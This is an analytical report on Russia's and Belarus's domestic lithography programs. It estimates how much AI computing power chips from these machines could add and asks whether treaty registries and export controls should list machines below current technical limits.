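Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that the stolen files concerned how to set up chip production lines. This information would mostly help a fab get more out of machines it already has. It would be much less useful to Planar's engineers, who need to polish a lens or control a wafer stage. Press accounts don't list the files, so some may have covered lithography tool design, but there is no public evidence that any reached ZNTC or Planar.

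### What the new machines still import

Neither ZNTC nor Planar publishes a parts list, so the known imports are probably only some of the total. The clearest known import is the optical material in Lassard's excimer lasers. Frontier India also lists electronics and precision components among what Russia would need to make at home for a fully independent industry.

CNews' *V Rossii sozdajut lazery na baze otechestvennyh kristallov dlya proizvodstva chipov* describes a state project for lasers based on Russian crystals. The project's documents allow foreign raw materials where there is a technical justification, so a machine that officials call domestic could contain a good deal of foreign material. Anything Planar makes in Minsk is also an import for Russia, although a fairly safe one.

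ZNTC's head says sanctions have already delayed the 130 nm project by about four months, which is a short delay for a five-year contract. Small production runs also make shortages easier to get around. Larger production would be harder to hide, but a few discreet shipments might supply enough optical material for all the lasers Lassard plans to make in a year.

A fab also needs hundreds of other machines. Tom's Hardware reported in 2022 that Russia did not make the tools for etching, deposition, resist removal or inspection. Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Breakthrough 65 nm Chipmaking Machines* reports that in December 2025 Russia presented its own etching and deposition systems for the 65 nm generation. If they work as announced, they are two generations ahead of the country's best lithography prototype.

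A lack of money also holds the program back. Ekonomichna Pravda puts state spending on chipmaking equipment at 100 billion roubles, or about $1.1 billion, for 2023 to 2025. ASML spends at least three times as much on development in a single year. According to 3DTested's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry*, a program running to 2030 is supposed to result in 70% of tools and materials being made locally. The $2.54 billion has to cover every kind of chipmaking equipment, not just lithography.

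### Targets and outcomes

| Target | Date set or reported | Promised for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm tool in production | By January 2024 | 2024 | Development finished in March 2025; first delivery due December 2026 |
| 130 nm tool | December 2021 | End of 2026 | Prototype; test results not public |
| Tests of the 193 nm laser | October 2024 | 2025 | Minister reported successful tests in September 2026 |
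| 65 nm chips | By May 2024 | 2026 | No reported mass production |
| 28 nm chips | 2022 | 2030 | Moved up to 2027 by May 2024; a fab now expected in 2028–2030 |
| 14 nm chips | By May 2024 | 2030 | No domestic tool |
| 7 nm tool | 2022 | 2028 | No reported test machine; new roadmap puts chips below 10 nm in 2033–2036 |

The targets for ZNTC's machines have slipped by one to three years. The industry ministry promised production of 350 nm equipment for 2024, but the first delivery is due in 2026. It promised production of 130 nm equipment for 2026, but www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026) gives ZNTC's starting date as 2027, and Shilov's estimate would make the delay three years.

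The more distant targets have slipped much further. In 2022 the Institute of Applied Physics in Nizhny Novgorod promised a 7 nm machine in six years. By 2025 the equivalent machine in the EUV roadmap was eight to eleven years away. The 130 nm machine has a state contract with stages and penalties, which gives ZNTC a reason to agree to a date it can roughly meet, whereas the institute hoped the first machine in its 7 nm plan would, among other things, attract investors.

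The 28 nm target is the hardest to explain, because a fab that opened on time would almost certainly need foreign immersion scanners. Konstantin Trushkin, deputy director of the Russian processor designer MCST, expects a 28 nm fab to open between 2028 and 2030 and Russian-made server processors to follow by 2031, according to Notebookcheck's *Russia aims for homegrown 28 nm chips by 2030*. Chipmakers elsewhere use immersion scanners for that generation. ZNTC's plans, as Frontier India describes them, stop at 65 nm, which a 193 nm scanner can print without immersion. The EUV roadmap includes a 28 nm machine due between 2029 and 2032, but even on schedule it would probably come too late to equip a fab by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* leaves open when Russian tools will get past 130 nm.

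### How long did it take elsewhere?

The table pairs each light source with a chip generation that used it for the finest layers.

| Light source | Chip generation | Start of production | Years since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 nm | 350 nm | 1993 | – |
| 248 nm | 250 nm | 1996 | 3 |
| 193 nm | 90 nm | 2003 | 7 |
| 193 nm, immersion | 45 nm | 2007 | 4 |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 7 nm | 2018 | 11 |

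The leading chipmakers took 14 years to go from 350 nm chips to immersion. The gaps in the table are much shorter than the development times because the vendors worked on several generations at once. Tom's Hardware quotes Chkhalo as saying that ASML spent almost 20 years on EUV. Vendors could afford this because chipmakers around the world were waiting to buy the tools.

Russia has the advantage of knowing which approaches worked, but China had it too and still progressed slowly. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known maker of lithography tools, began in 2002 and took about 16 years to get a 193 nm scanner for the 90 nm generation through state acceptance tests. According to reports in 2020, an immersion machine was due within about two years, but by late 2025 there was still no sign of one in volume production.

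SMEE also had far more support than ZNTC. China's national chip fund raised about $47 billion in its 2024 round alone, more than 18 times the size of the Russian equipment program. The fund covers the whole chip industry, so the comparison overstates the difference, but Chinese toolmakers also have large fabs nearby whose operators badly want alternatives to ASML. Even so, the American Enterprise Institute proposed in April 2026 stopping all lithography exports to China and restricting service on the immersion machines already there. Those measures would achieve little if Chinese companies could already replace the machines.

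### When could Russia have a production immersion scanner?

A production immersion scanner here means a machine that Russia and Belarus built and that a fab uses to print wafers for sale. Prototypes and used ASML machines don't count.

The estimate starts with the 90 nm scanner, for which the ministry was choosing a contractor in September 2026. It assumes that:

- work on that scanner begins in early 2027;
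- each new machine takes five years from contract to accepted prototype, as the 130 nm contract allows;
- delivery takes another 21 months, the interval planned for the Progress STP-350;
- the fab then needs a year to get the machine ready for regular production.

| Scenario | 90 nm scanner accepted | Immersion prototype accepted | Immersion scanner in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion work starts in early 2029, before the 90 nm scanner is finished | Early 2032 | Early 2034 | Late 2036 |
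| Immersion work starts when the 90 nm scanner is finished | Early 2032 | Early 2037 | Late 2039 |
| As in the row above, but each prototype takes two years longer | Early 2034 | Early 2041 | Late 2043 |

Two rough checks give similar dates. If Russia took as long as the leading chipmakers to get from 350 nm to immersion, counting from the first STP-350 delivery, it would get there at the end of 2040. SMEE has gone 23 years without a production immersion scanner, and the same span from 2021, when ZNTC started developing chipmaking equipment, would end in 2044. The second comparison might be too pessimistic, because Planar has long experience, or too optimistic, because SMEE has greater resources.

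An immersion machine would probably take more than five years to prototype. Its lens has to work with a film of moving water, and the most powerful immersion lenses need curved mirrors as well as glass. Printing 45 nm lines would also require an overlay of about 15 nm, less than a third of Planar's best published figure.

The dates also assume that engineering continues at roughly its present speed. AI could speed up the design of lenses and control software, but it would probably do less to speed up polishing, crystal growth or months of test wafer runs.

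The table also holds only if someone pays for the machine. Tom's Hardware describes the EUV roadmap as a way to replace deep ultraviolet tools, and the state may decide it can't afford both. If it funds only EUV, Russia might have neither kind of machine in 2040.

### What could bring the date forward?

Chinese help would make the biggest difference. Shagina and Kilcrease (2022) argued that active support for Russia would probably violate allied export controls and put China's own chip ambitions at risk. That argument still holds for Chinese chipmakers that need ASML to service their machines, but it is weaker for SMEE, which has less to lose because it has been on an American blacklist since December 2022. If Western governments cut off servicing altogether, as the American Enterprise Institute suggests, China would have one less reason to withhold help from Russia.

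China could help with parts or with complete machines. Lens blanks, sensors, stage motors and precision machine tools for making large lenses would speed up Planar's work. Chinese firms already supply such machine tools to Russia's arms industry, according to Kyiv Independent's *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*. A complete SMEE scanner would immediately give Russian fabs something better than the 130 nm stepper, but it would take away ZNTC's few customers. Russia could then get finer chips sooner but might delay its own immersion scanner or never build one.

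A used immersion machine would be another shortcut for the fabs. The oldest ones date from the mid-2000s, and some will eventually reach the same resellers that now trade in PAS 5500 parts. An immersion scanner would be much harder to install and maintain without ASML's engineers. Russian specialists might need years to get one working, but they would probably manage it before 2040.

Stolen designs would help less than either, unless experienced people came with them. A drawing gives the shape of a lens but not the many small corrections a polisher makes to reach it. Former ASML engineers reportedly built the prototype EUV machine in China, and Russia would have to attract people like them. Sanctions make working in Russia a crime for many of these engineers, and the Rotterdam case showed that even sending files can be a crime.

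## Could chips made on these machines add much to the world's AI computing power?

The machines that Russia and Belarus have built so far could add almost nothing to the world's AI computing power. If twenty of the planned 130 nm steppers made only AI chips, a year's output would have about the computing power of 8,000 Nvidia H100s. The world's chipmakers now produce that much in roughly two hours. The Russian chips would also need up to twenty times as much electricity for the same work. Twenty 28 nm machines could supply 1 or 2% of world output, but Russia has no such machine and no firm plan to build one.

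These figures are in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's number. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nobody has designed a Russian AI chip for the 130 nm generation, so the estimate below starts with wafers and transistors instead of a chip's specifications, then corrects for speed.

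### Wafers from one machine

A machine's yearly output of finished wafers is

wafers per year = wafers per hour × 8,760 × share of time in use / exposures per wafer

The Progress STP-350 exposes 43 wafers of 200 mm an hour. If we assume that it runs 70% of the time and that each wafer needs 25 exposures, one machine could process about 10,500 wafers a year (43 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 / 25). The assumed 25 exposures are close to the 27 masks in the 90 nm set that Planar's engineers described.

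The speed of the 130 nm stepper isn't public, so the estimate uses 43 wafers an hour for it too, which may be too low. According to www1.ru, ASML's machines for the 130 nm generation process up to 180 wafers an hour and SMEE's about 120. At ASML's speed, the estimated output would be about four times as high.

A fab can also use its best machines only for the layers that need them. If the 130 nm steppers printed only the ten finest layers, each could process two and a half times as many wafers, but the fab would need about thirty STP-350s to print the rest. If the 130 nm steppers also matched ASML's speed, twenty of them could produce about ten times as much as the estimate below.

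### How many wafers match one H100?

The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon. The Northwood version of Intel's Pentium 4 is a good comparison for the 130 nm generation. Safari Books Online's *Pentium 4 processor variants* gives it 55 million transistors on 146 mm², and Tom's Hardware's *Pentium 4/2200 vs. Athlon XP 2000+* gives the same area. At that density, 80 billion transistors would cover about 212,000 mm². A 200 mm wafer covers 31,400 mm², so the transistors would fill nearly seven wafers.

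Chips of the 350 nm generation are far less dense. Intel's Pentium MMX, a 350 nm chip, had 4.5 million transistors on 141 mm². At that density, one H100's transistors would fill about 80 wafers. One STP-350 running all year could print about as many transistors as 130 H100s contain.

Twenty 130 nm machines would produce about 211,000 wafers a year, enough for as many transistors as 31,000 H100s contain. Twenty is the midpoint of the 15 to 25 machines that Russia reportedly needs over five to seven years. This estimate assumes that all of them would make AI chips, but in practice they would also have to make the industrial and military chips that the state is paying for.

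Seven wafers is a reasonable middle figure, but judging by published scaling models, it could be off by a factor of three either way. Sarangi and Baas (2021), in *DeepScaleTool*, fitted curves to Intel's data and found that a circuit shrinks by a factor of about 755 between the 130 nm and 7 nm generations. An earlier model by Stillmaker and Baas put the factor at only 110. The H100, made on a process slightly finer than 7 nm, is 261 times as dense as the Pentium 4. Multiplying the H100's area by 110 would give about three wafers, and multiplying it by 755 would give about twenty.

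None of these figures allows for chips lost to defects or cut off by the wafer's edge. In a simple model, the share of chips without a fatal defect is e^(−area × defect density). With one fatal defect per five square centimetres, about 75% of Pentium 4-sized chips would work, but only 38% of chips that filled the STP-350's 22 × 22 mm field. The fab would get more working silicon from small chips, but it would have to connect more of them.

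### Slower transistors

Transistors of the 130 nm generation also switch more slowly. Sarangi and Baas found that the delay of a logic gate falls by a factor of 2.42 from 130 nm to 45 nm. Later generations brought smaller improvements, with delay falling only 7.5% from 10 nm to 7 nm. Nvidia's 130 nm graphics chips ran at 400 to 500 MHz and the H100 runs at about 1.8 GHz, which suggests a total speedup of roughly four times.

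The 130 nm Pentium 4, which reached 3.2 GHz, is an apparent exception. Intel achieved that clock speed by splitting each instruction into many short steps and accepting high power consumption. AI chips get most of their speed from doing many calculations at once, so their designers would have little reason to do the same.

Dividing 31,000 by four gives about 7,800 H100-equivalents a year, each requiring 27 wafers. If a processed wafer cost $1,000, which is only a guess, the silicon alone for each H100-equivalent would cost $27,000. Epoch AI lists the price of a real H100 as $25,000.

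### The electricity bill

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. A widely used table by Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, reproduced by Sze, who designs efficient AI hardware at MIT, gives the energy these steps take at 45 nm. A 16-bit floating-point multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and an addition takes 0.4 pJ, for a total of 1.5 pJ. Sarangi and Baas estimate that a chip uses four times as much energy at 130 nm as at 45 nm, so the two steps would take about 6 pJ on a 130 nm chip.

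For recent chips, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15 pJ per 16-bit operation, or 0.3 pJ for the pair. The 130 nm chip therefore needs about twenty times as much energy for the same arithmetic.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so at the same ratio its 130 nm equivalent would draw 14 kW. According to Epoch AI, a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips, so each H100-equivalent would need 28 kW, compared with 1.4 kW for a real H100. Running the chips the twenty machines make in a year would take about 220 megawatts (MW). At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $134 million a year. That is $17,000 for each H100-equivalent, so eighteen months of electricity would cost more than buying an H100.

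This may overstate the difference, because chips also use energy to move data, and that energy has fallen less. Reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 pJ in Horowitz's table, or 20 pJ per bit, while the 2023 figure is about 5 pJ per bit. An H100 at full speed uses about 0.7 pJ per 16-bit operation, and only about a fifth of that goes to arithmetic. If the arithmetic took twenty times as much energy and everything else four times as much, total consumption would rise about sevenfold, and the yearly bill would be about $49 million. But the H100's internal wires and memories would probably need more than four times as much energy at 130 nm, so the real bill should lie between $49 million and the earlier estimate.

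Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. The 130 nm chips would provide a tenth of that computing power and draw 0.5 to 1.3 times as much electricity.

### Set against world output

The five largest designers of AI chips shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, based on the 2.96 million and 65.5% share that Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives for Nvidia. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the year's output would be about 33 million H100-equivalents, or 3,800 an hour.

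Other figures fit this estimate reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) equates 12 million H100-equivalents with 27% of the computing power deployed worldwide in July, which implies a total of about 44 million. The sales figures imply only about 33 million by then. Liang's 12 million includes sites still under construction, which probably explains most of the difference.

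The next table repeats the calculation for other chip generations, always with twenty machines, 43 wafers an hour and 25 exposures per wafer. For 65 nm it uses the transistor density of Intel's Core 2 Duo, which has an area of 143 mm² and, according to Harvey Mudd College's *Processor Case Study*, 291 million transistors. For 28 nm it uses the density of Nvidia's 2015 Titan X graphics chip, which has 8 billion transistors on 601 mm².

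| Chip generation | 200 mm wafers to hold an H100's transistors | H100s' worth of transistors per year | H100-equivalents per year, corrected for speed | Power to run a year's output | Share of 2026 world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 80 | 2,600 | 250 | 130 MW | 0.0007% |
| 130 nm | 6.8 | 31,000 | 7,800 | 220 MW | 0.02% |
| 65 nm | 1.25 | 170,000 | 77,000 | 860 MW | 0.2% |
| 28 nm | 0.19 | 1.1 million | 650,000 | 2,700 MW | 2% |

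The speed corrections are factors of about 11, 4, 2.2 and 1.7. The power figures are upper estimates because they are calculated as if a chip's total consumption rose by the same factors as the consumption of its arithmetic, about 390, 20, 8 and 3. The 350 nm figures are the roughest because they rest on textbook scaling rules, under which energy per operation grows with the cube of the feature size.

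Even if the figure in the 130 nm row were ten times too low, the share would still be only about a quarter of one percent. Epoch AI's estimates are usually uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is too little to matter here. The Russian share would also shrink while the machines were being built, unless the rest of the world's output stopped growing.

The 28 nm row is different because its output is substantial. A 28 nm wafer usually needs 40 or more exposures, but that would still leave about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, a yearly rate of about 530,000. Twenty immersion scanners, even slow ones, could therefore bring a country close to Huawei's level at the end of 2025, if it had the memory and the rest of the fab.

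A working EUV machine would matter even more. One machine could print the finest layers of about 600,000 H100-sized chips a year, assuming it processes the 60 wafers an hour that Chkhalo hopes for, each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, and each 200 mm wafer holds about 25 chips. The country would also need immersion scanners for many of the other layers.

### Could multiple patterning close the gap?

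The 130 nm stepper has a 193 nm laser and might eventually print a half-pitch of 65 to 97 nm in a single exposure, depending on its lens. That could be enough for the 90 nm generation. The first 90 nm Pentium 4 had three times as many transistors per square millimetre as the 130 nm version.

Splitting each fine layer between two exposures would halve the half-pitch again, to between 33 and 49 nm. The finest wiring on a 28 nm chip has a half-pitch of about 45 nm, so in theory the optics could reach that generation. The extra exposures would slow production, but the gain in density would far outweigh this. If the fab reached 65 nm by printing ten of the 25 layers twice, it would make 29% fewer wafers, but each would hold more than five times as many transistors. Twenty machines would then yield about 55,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 0.17% of world output. At 28 nm, with perhaps 60 exposures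 per wafer, they would yield about 270,000.

Overlay is an obstacle because 45 nm lines would require the machine to align the two exposures to within about 5 nm. Planar's best published figure is ten times that, and a tenfold improvement in one generation would be surprising.

Self-aligned patterning avoids part of this problem. The fab prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls of film for every line printed. The thickness of the film, which a fab can control very well, sets much of the spacing. But this makes only regular rows of lines. The fab still has to cut them in the right places and connect them to the layers above and below, and those steps need accurate overlay.

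A measured overlay of 10 nm or less would justify revising these estimates upwards. A finer test pattern would be much weaker evidence, because it could be printed in a single layer.

### Would a different chip design help?

The calculation already makes the generous assumption that Russian designers could do as much with each transistor as Nvidia does. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) lists using smaller number formats, skipping zeros and arranging data better among the ways to make future AI chips more efficient. These methods don't depend on lithography, and a 130 nm chip could use many of them. In Horowitz's table, for example, an 8-bit multiplication and addition together take 0.23 pJ, less than a sixth of the 16-bit figure. But designers of advanced chips use the same methods, so the gap between generations remains.

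A chip that does only neural-network arithmetic might still beat a scaled-down H100, which spends many transistors on other functions. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip used in its data centres since 2015, provides a test. It covers at most 331 mm² and performs 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, while the H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion. About 21.5 TPUs match one H100 and together cover 0.23 of a 200 mm wafer. At that rate, twenty machines at 28 nm could make about 930,000 H100-equivalents a year, 1.4 times the figure in the table. The 21.5 TPUs would together draw 2.3 times as much power as an H100, less than the factor of three assumed above. The transistor method therefore seems sound, at least at 28 nm.

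The same chip shows a weakness in H100-equivalents, which measure operations per second but not memory speed. The chip can fetch only 34 gigabytes a second from memory, about a hundredth of the H100's rate. For work limited by memory speed, such as generating text for a few users, it would take about a hundred of these chips to match one H100.

Memory also narrows the energy gap between old and new chips. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip reads each of the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory and uses it once. Reading a 16-bit weight from modern memory takes about 80 pJ. The arithmetic adds 6 pJ on a 130 nm chip or 0.3 pJ on a recent one, so the two systems would use similar amounts of energy if nothing else differed. To save energy, operators normally serve many users at once, so that each weight read from memory is used in dozens of calculations. The 130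 nm chip then uses far more energy than the recent one. Old chips would therefore be less of a disadvantage for a small, private service than for a large commercial one or a training run.

Designers could avoid memory reads by building a model's weights into the chip. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each needs 32 billion bits. With one transistor per bit, at the Pentium 4's density, storing them would take about 2.7 wafers, and the arithmetic circuits would need additional space. The system could run only that model and could not train another, so its owner would first have to get a good model from somewhere else.

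Training also requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Even if each chip filled a 22 × 22 mm field, matching one H100 at 130 nm would take about 1,750 chips. Sending one bit between chips takes 1 to 10 pJ, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, so sending a 16-bit number takes 16 to 160 pJ, several times more than the calculation that uses it. One remedy is to leave the wafer whole and wire its chips together, as the American company Cerebras does with far more advanced wafers. Each 130 nm wafer would draw only about 500 watts, which is easy to cool. But the designers would have to route around every defect, and 27 wafers would still have to work together to match one H100.

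Sze also mentions more radical approaches, including computing inside the memory itself and moving data with light. Optical circuits suit old machines particularly well, because the channels that guide light through silicon are usually several hundred nanometres wide. But Sze lists manufacturing cost, yield and robustness among the challenges, and electronic circuits still have to store the data. The companies in Epoch AI's sales data, which supply the large majority of the world's AI computing power, all rely on digital electronic chips. Russia could make a breakthrough in these approaches on existing equipment, but the advance would be in design, and other countries could copy it with better machines.

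### Packaging is where a 350 nm machine fits

In an H100, the processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose wiring connects them. These wires are much wider than those inside the processor, so fabs can print them with i-line machines.

ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* describes a new i-line scanner that the company sells for advanced packaging, image sensors and other products. It has a resolution of 400 nm and a throughput of at least 270 wafers an hour. The STP-350 is rated for a finer resolution than that. So a machine can print the part that holds an AI processor and its memory together even if it is far too coarse to print the processor itself.

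One STP-350 could make far more interposers than processors. Suppose an interposer measures 2,000 mm², ten fit on a 200 mm wafer, and each wafer needs ten exposures. The machine could then expose about 26,000 wafers a year and make 264,000 interposers, but it could print the transistors of only 130 H100s in the same time.

In practice, an STP-350 would make fewer interposers than calculated. Packaging often uses thick resist that needs a lot of light. ASML designed new optics for the XT:260 to provide that light, and rates its throughput at a dose of 340 millijoules per square centimetre. The XT:260 can also handle warped wafers and wafers up to 1.7 mm thick, more than twice the usual 0.775 mm. ZNTC has published nothing comparable for the STP-350. Its exposure field is also smaller than the interposer, so each interposer would need several accurately aligned exposures. But even at a quarter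 of the calculated speed, one STP-350 could make 66,000 interposers a year.

This matters because packaging can limit AI chip production. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of processor chips, were the constraints in 2025. A few Russian steppers would not necessarily have relieved the shortage, because packaging also involves drilling connections through the silicon, thinning the wafers and bonding the parts, and a fab outside Russia can buy an i-line machine from ASML, Nikon or Canon.

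An interposer adds no computing power without processors and memory, which come from fabs that Russia doesn't have. But someone could use a 350 nm machine to finish chips from diverted or hidden parts. Ten thousand bare H100 processors would provide more computing power than the twenty 130 nm steppers could create in a year, and one STP-350 could make the interposers for them in a few weeks or months. Inspectors could prevent this by counting the processors and memory stacks, which are much scarcer than the machines that package them.

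### What if a treaty shrinks everyone else's supply?

The percentages so far compare Russia's possible output with that of a fast-growing industry. If an agreement stopped most production of AI chips, the same 7,800 H100-equivalents a year would be a much larger share of the new supply, and perhaps nearly all of the supply outside inspectors' control.

In absolute terms, that much computing power might be enough to train OpenAI's GPT-4 in about a year. Common estimates put GPT-4's training, which finished in 2022, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 7,800 H100-equivalents running for a year at a tenth of their peak speed would perform about 2.4 × 10^25. Assuming a tenth allows for some of the difficulty of coordinating more than 13 million separate chips, but the real speed might be lower. The 7,800 H100-equivalents would also be well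 above the size at which some proposed treaties would start restricting computing clusters.

But a state that wanted to break the treaty could more easily hide existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Hiding one in every 2,500 of them would provide as much computing power as a year's output from all twenty machines. The hidden chips would need about 11 MW, including overheads such as cooling, compared with as much as 220 MW for the domestic chips. They would also be ready at once, while making chips domestically would require a fab that processed 211,000 wafers a year for that purpose alone. Inspectors would probably have several chances to notice a project of that size, for example through its electricity supply or its orders for blank wafers.

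Chips made on old machines would matter more the longer a freeze lasted. AI chips last for several years, though nobody is sure how many. Under a long freeze, hidden H100s would gradually fail, while a fab with working steppers could keep making replacements. After ten years, twenty machines could have produced 78,000 H100-equivalents, although running all those chips could take as much as 2,200 MW, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Better training methods would also let the same computing power produce more capable AI. A treaty meant to last two or three years could leave 130 nm output out of its estimates of hidden computing power with little risk, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need to include it.

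## Should a registry list machines that cannot print AI chips?

A registry should probably list machines that cannot print AI chips, but with only a short entry for each. The Russian and Belarusian steppers fall below every technical limit in current treaty proposals and export controls, so a registry that copied those limits would leave them out. Inspectors would then have to trust a state's claim that its machines were below the limit, because the state would never have to describe them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, created a similar exemption in 1974 and is still fixing the problems it caused.

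### What the treaty proposals cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty text. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. States would have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Within 120 days, they would give a treaty body a register of these clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

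The draft has separate rules for chipmaking tools. It controls the sale and transfer of any equipment used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. States outside the agreement would normally be refused such equipment. Even a sale inside a member state would need the consensus of an executive council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about tools than about chips because chips last only a few years, while a factory can keep making new ones. They worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft also restricts research into better ways of fabricating AI chips. But its articles set up no register of tools like the one for clusters, and they leave the methods for monitoring factories to a still-unwritten annex.

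The draft defines advanced chips as those made on a 28 nm process or a finer one, and treats AI chips as a subset of these. A 130 nm chip is therefore not an AI chip, even if it does only neural-network arithmetic, and the controls on tools do not cover the Russian machines that print such chips. But the limit on clusters depends on computing power, so a large enough cluster of 130 nm chips would have to be in a declared facility. On the previous section's estimates, one 130 nm stepper could print 16 H100-equivalents in about two weeks, while one Progress STP-350 would take about 15 months.

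A machine could also come under the controls without any change to its hardware. If the owner of an STP-350 began making interposers for AI chips, the machine would become packaging equipment, which the definition includes. A definition that depends on what the owner is printing is hard to use in a registry.

Other proposals concentrate on the most advanced factories. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest a registry of production facilities at the main bottlenecks in the supply chain. They count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and expect that tracking critical machines such as EUV tools could prevent covert production for years. They include a caveat about "alternative chip production pathways". A domestic stepper program is one such pathway, though a slow one. They mention 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000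 H100-equivalents as possible cluster limits without choosing one, and warn that 20 sites with 5,000 chips each might be able to train a model together. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work also emphasizes where AI chips are and how their owners use them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical scheme that comes closer to a tool registry. Inspectors would search fabs for undeclared machines, but states would have to report only "cutting-edge" ones, which would exclude the STP-350 however the term is interpreted.

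*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims to check activities that use thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, but suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical. It describes six layers of verification: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. None is an inventory of chipmaking tools. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also focuses on verification hardware in data centres.

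Proposals from 2026 don't fill the gap either, and they barely mention small toolmakers. AMC Insights (2026) proposes a monitoring network, fed partly by semiconductor export data, and routine inspections of "top-tier facilities". Export data would miss a stepper that ZNTC delivers from Zelenograd to a Moscow factory, and the inspections would miss both sites because neither is top-tier. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) ask how to verify that nobody has tampered with a chip during its design or manufacture, not how to count machines.

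### Where export controls draw the line

Export controls set precise limits for lithography tools. The common list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member and Belarus is not. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022) gives the European Union's version, in which entry 3B001.f covers steppers and scanners that use light or X-rays and have either a wavelength shorter than 193 nm or a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories* reproduces a version of the American list with the same limits.

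The list calculates that feature size with the Rayleigh formula, fixing k1 at 0.35. This value leaves the best immersion scanners just outside the common list, although Chinese fabs use such machines to make AI chips. The scanners have an NA of 1.35, so their calculated feature size is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nm. The formula also assumes a single exposure per layer, but chipmakers had already moved to multiple patterning by 2019. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a misunderstanding of this process in that year's export controls.

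The United States and the Netherlands have since added their own limits. The American rule of October 2023 lowers k1 to 0.25, which reduces the calculated feature size of immersion scanners to 36 nm. It covers machines with a calculated feature size of 45 nm or less and an overlay limit of 2.4 nm, meaning that the same machine can place one layer on another to within that distance. The Dutch rule began in 2023 with an overlay limit of 1.5 nm, and the government extended it to 2.4 nm in September 2024. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia can block changes to the common list, which helps explain why these limits are national. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress, would extend American controls to exporters in allied countries. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets.

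The next table uses the apertures estimated earlier for the two Russian machines, 0.56 to 0.63 for the STP-350 and 0.59 to 0.89 for the 130 nm stepper.

| Limit | Progress STP-350 | 130 nm stepper |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength shorter than 193 nm (common list) | About 355 nm | 193 nm |
| Feature size of 45 nm or less at k1 = 0.35 (common list) | 197–222 nm | 76–114 nm |
| Feature size of 45 nm or less at k1 = 0.25 (American rule) | 141–158 nm | 54–81 nm |
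| Overlay of 2.4 nm or less (American and Dutch rules) | Not published | Not published; Planar's best earlier figure is 50 nm |
| Chips of 28 nm or finer (MIRI draft) | 350 nm | 130 nm |

Neither machine meets any of these limits, although the stepper's laser is exactly at the wavelength boundary. A better lens alone would not change this, because a feature size of 45 nm at a wavelength of 193 nm and a k1 of 0.25 requires an NA of 1.07, which is impossible without immersion. The American rule would therefore never cover a dry 193 nm stepper, however accurate its overlay became. Yet with multiple patterning, such a machine could in theory make chips of the 28 nm generation.

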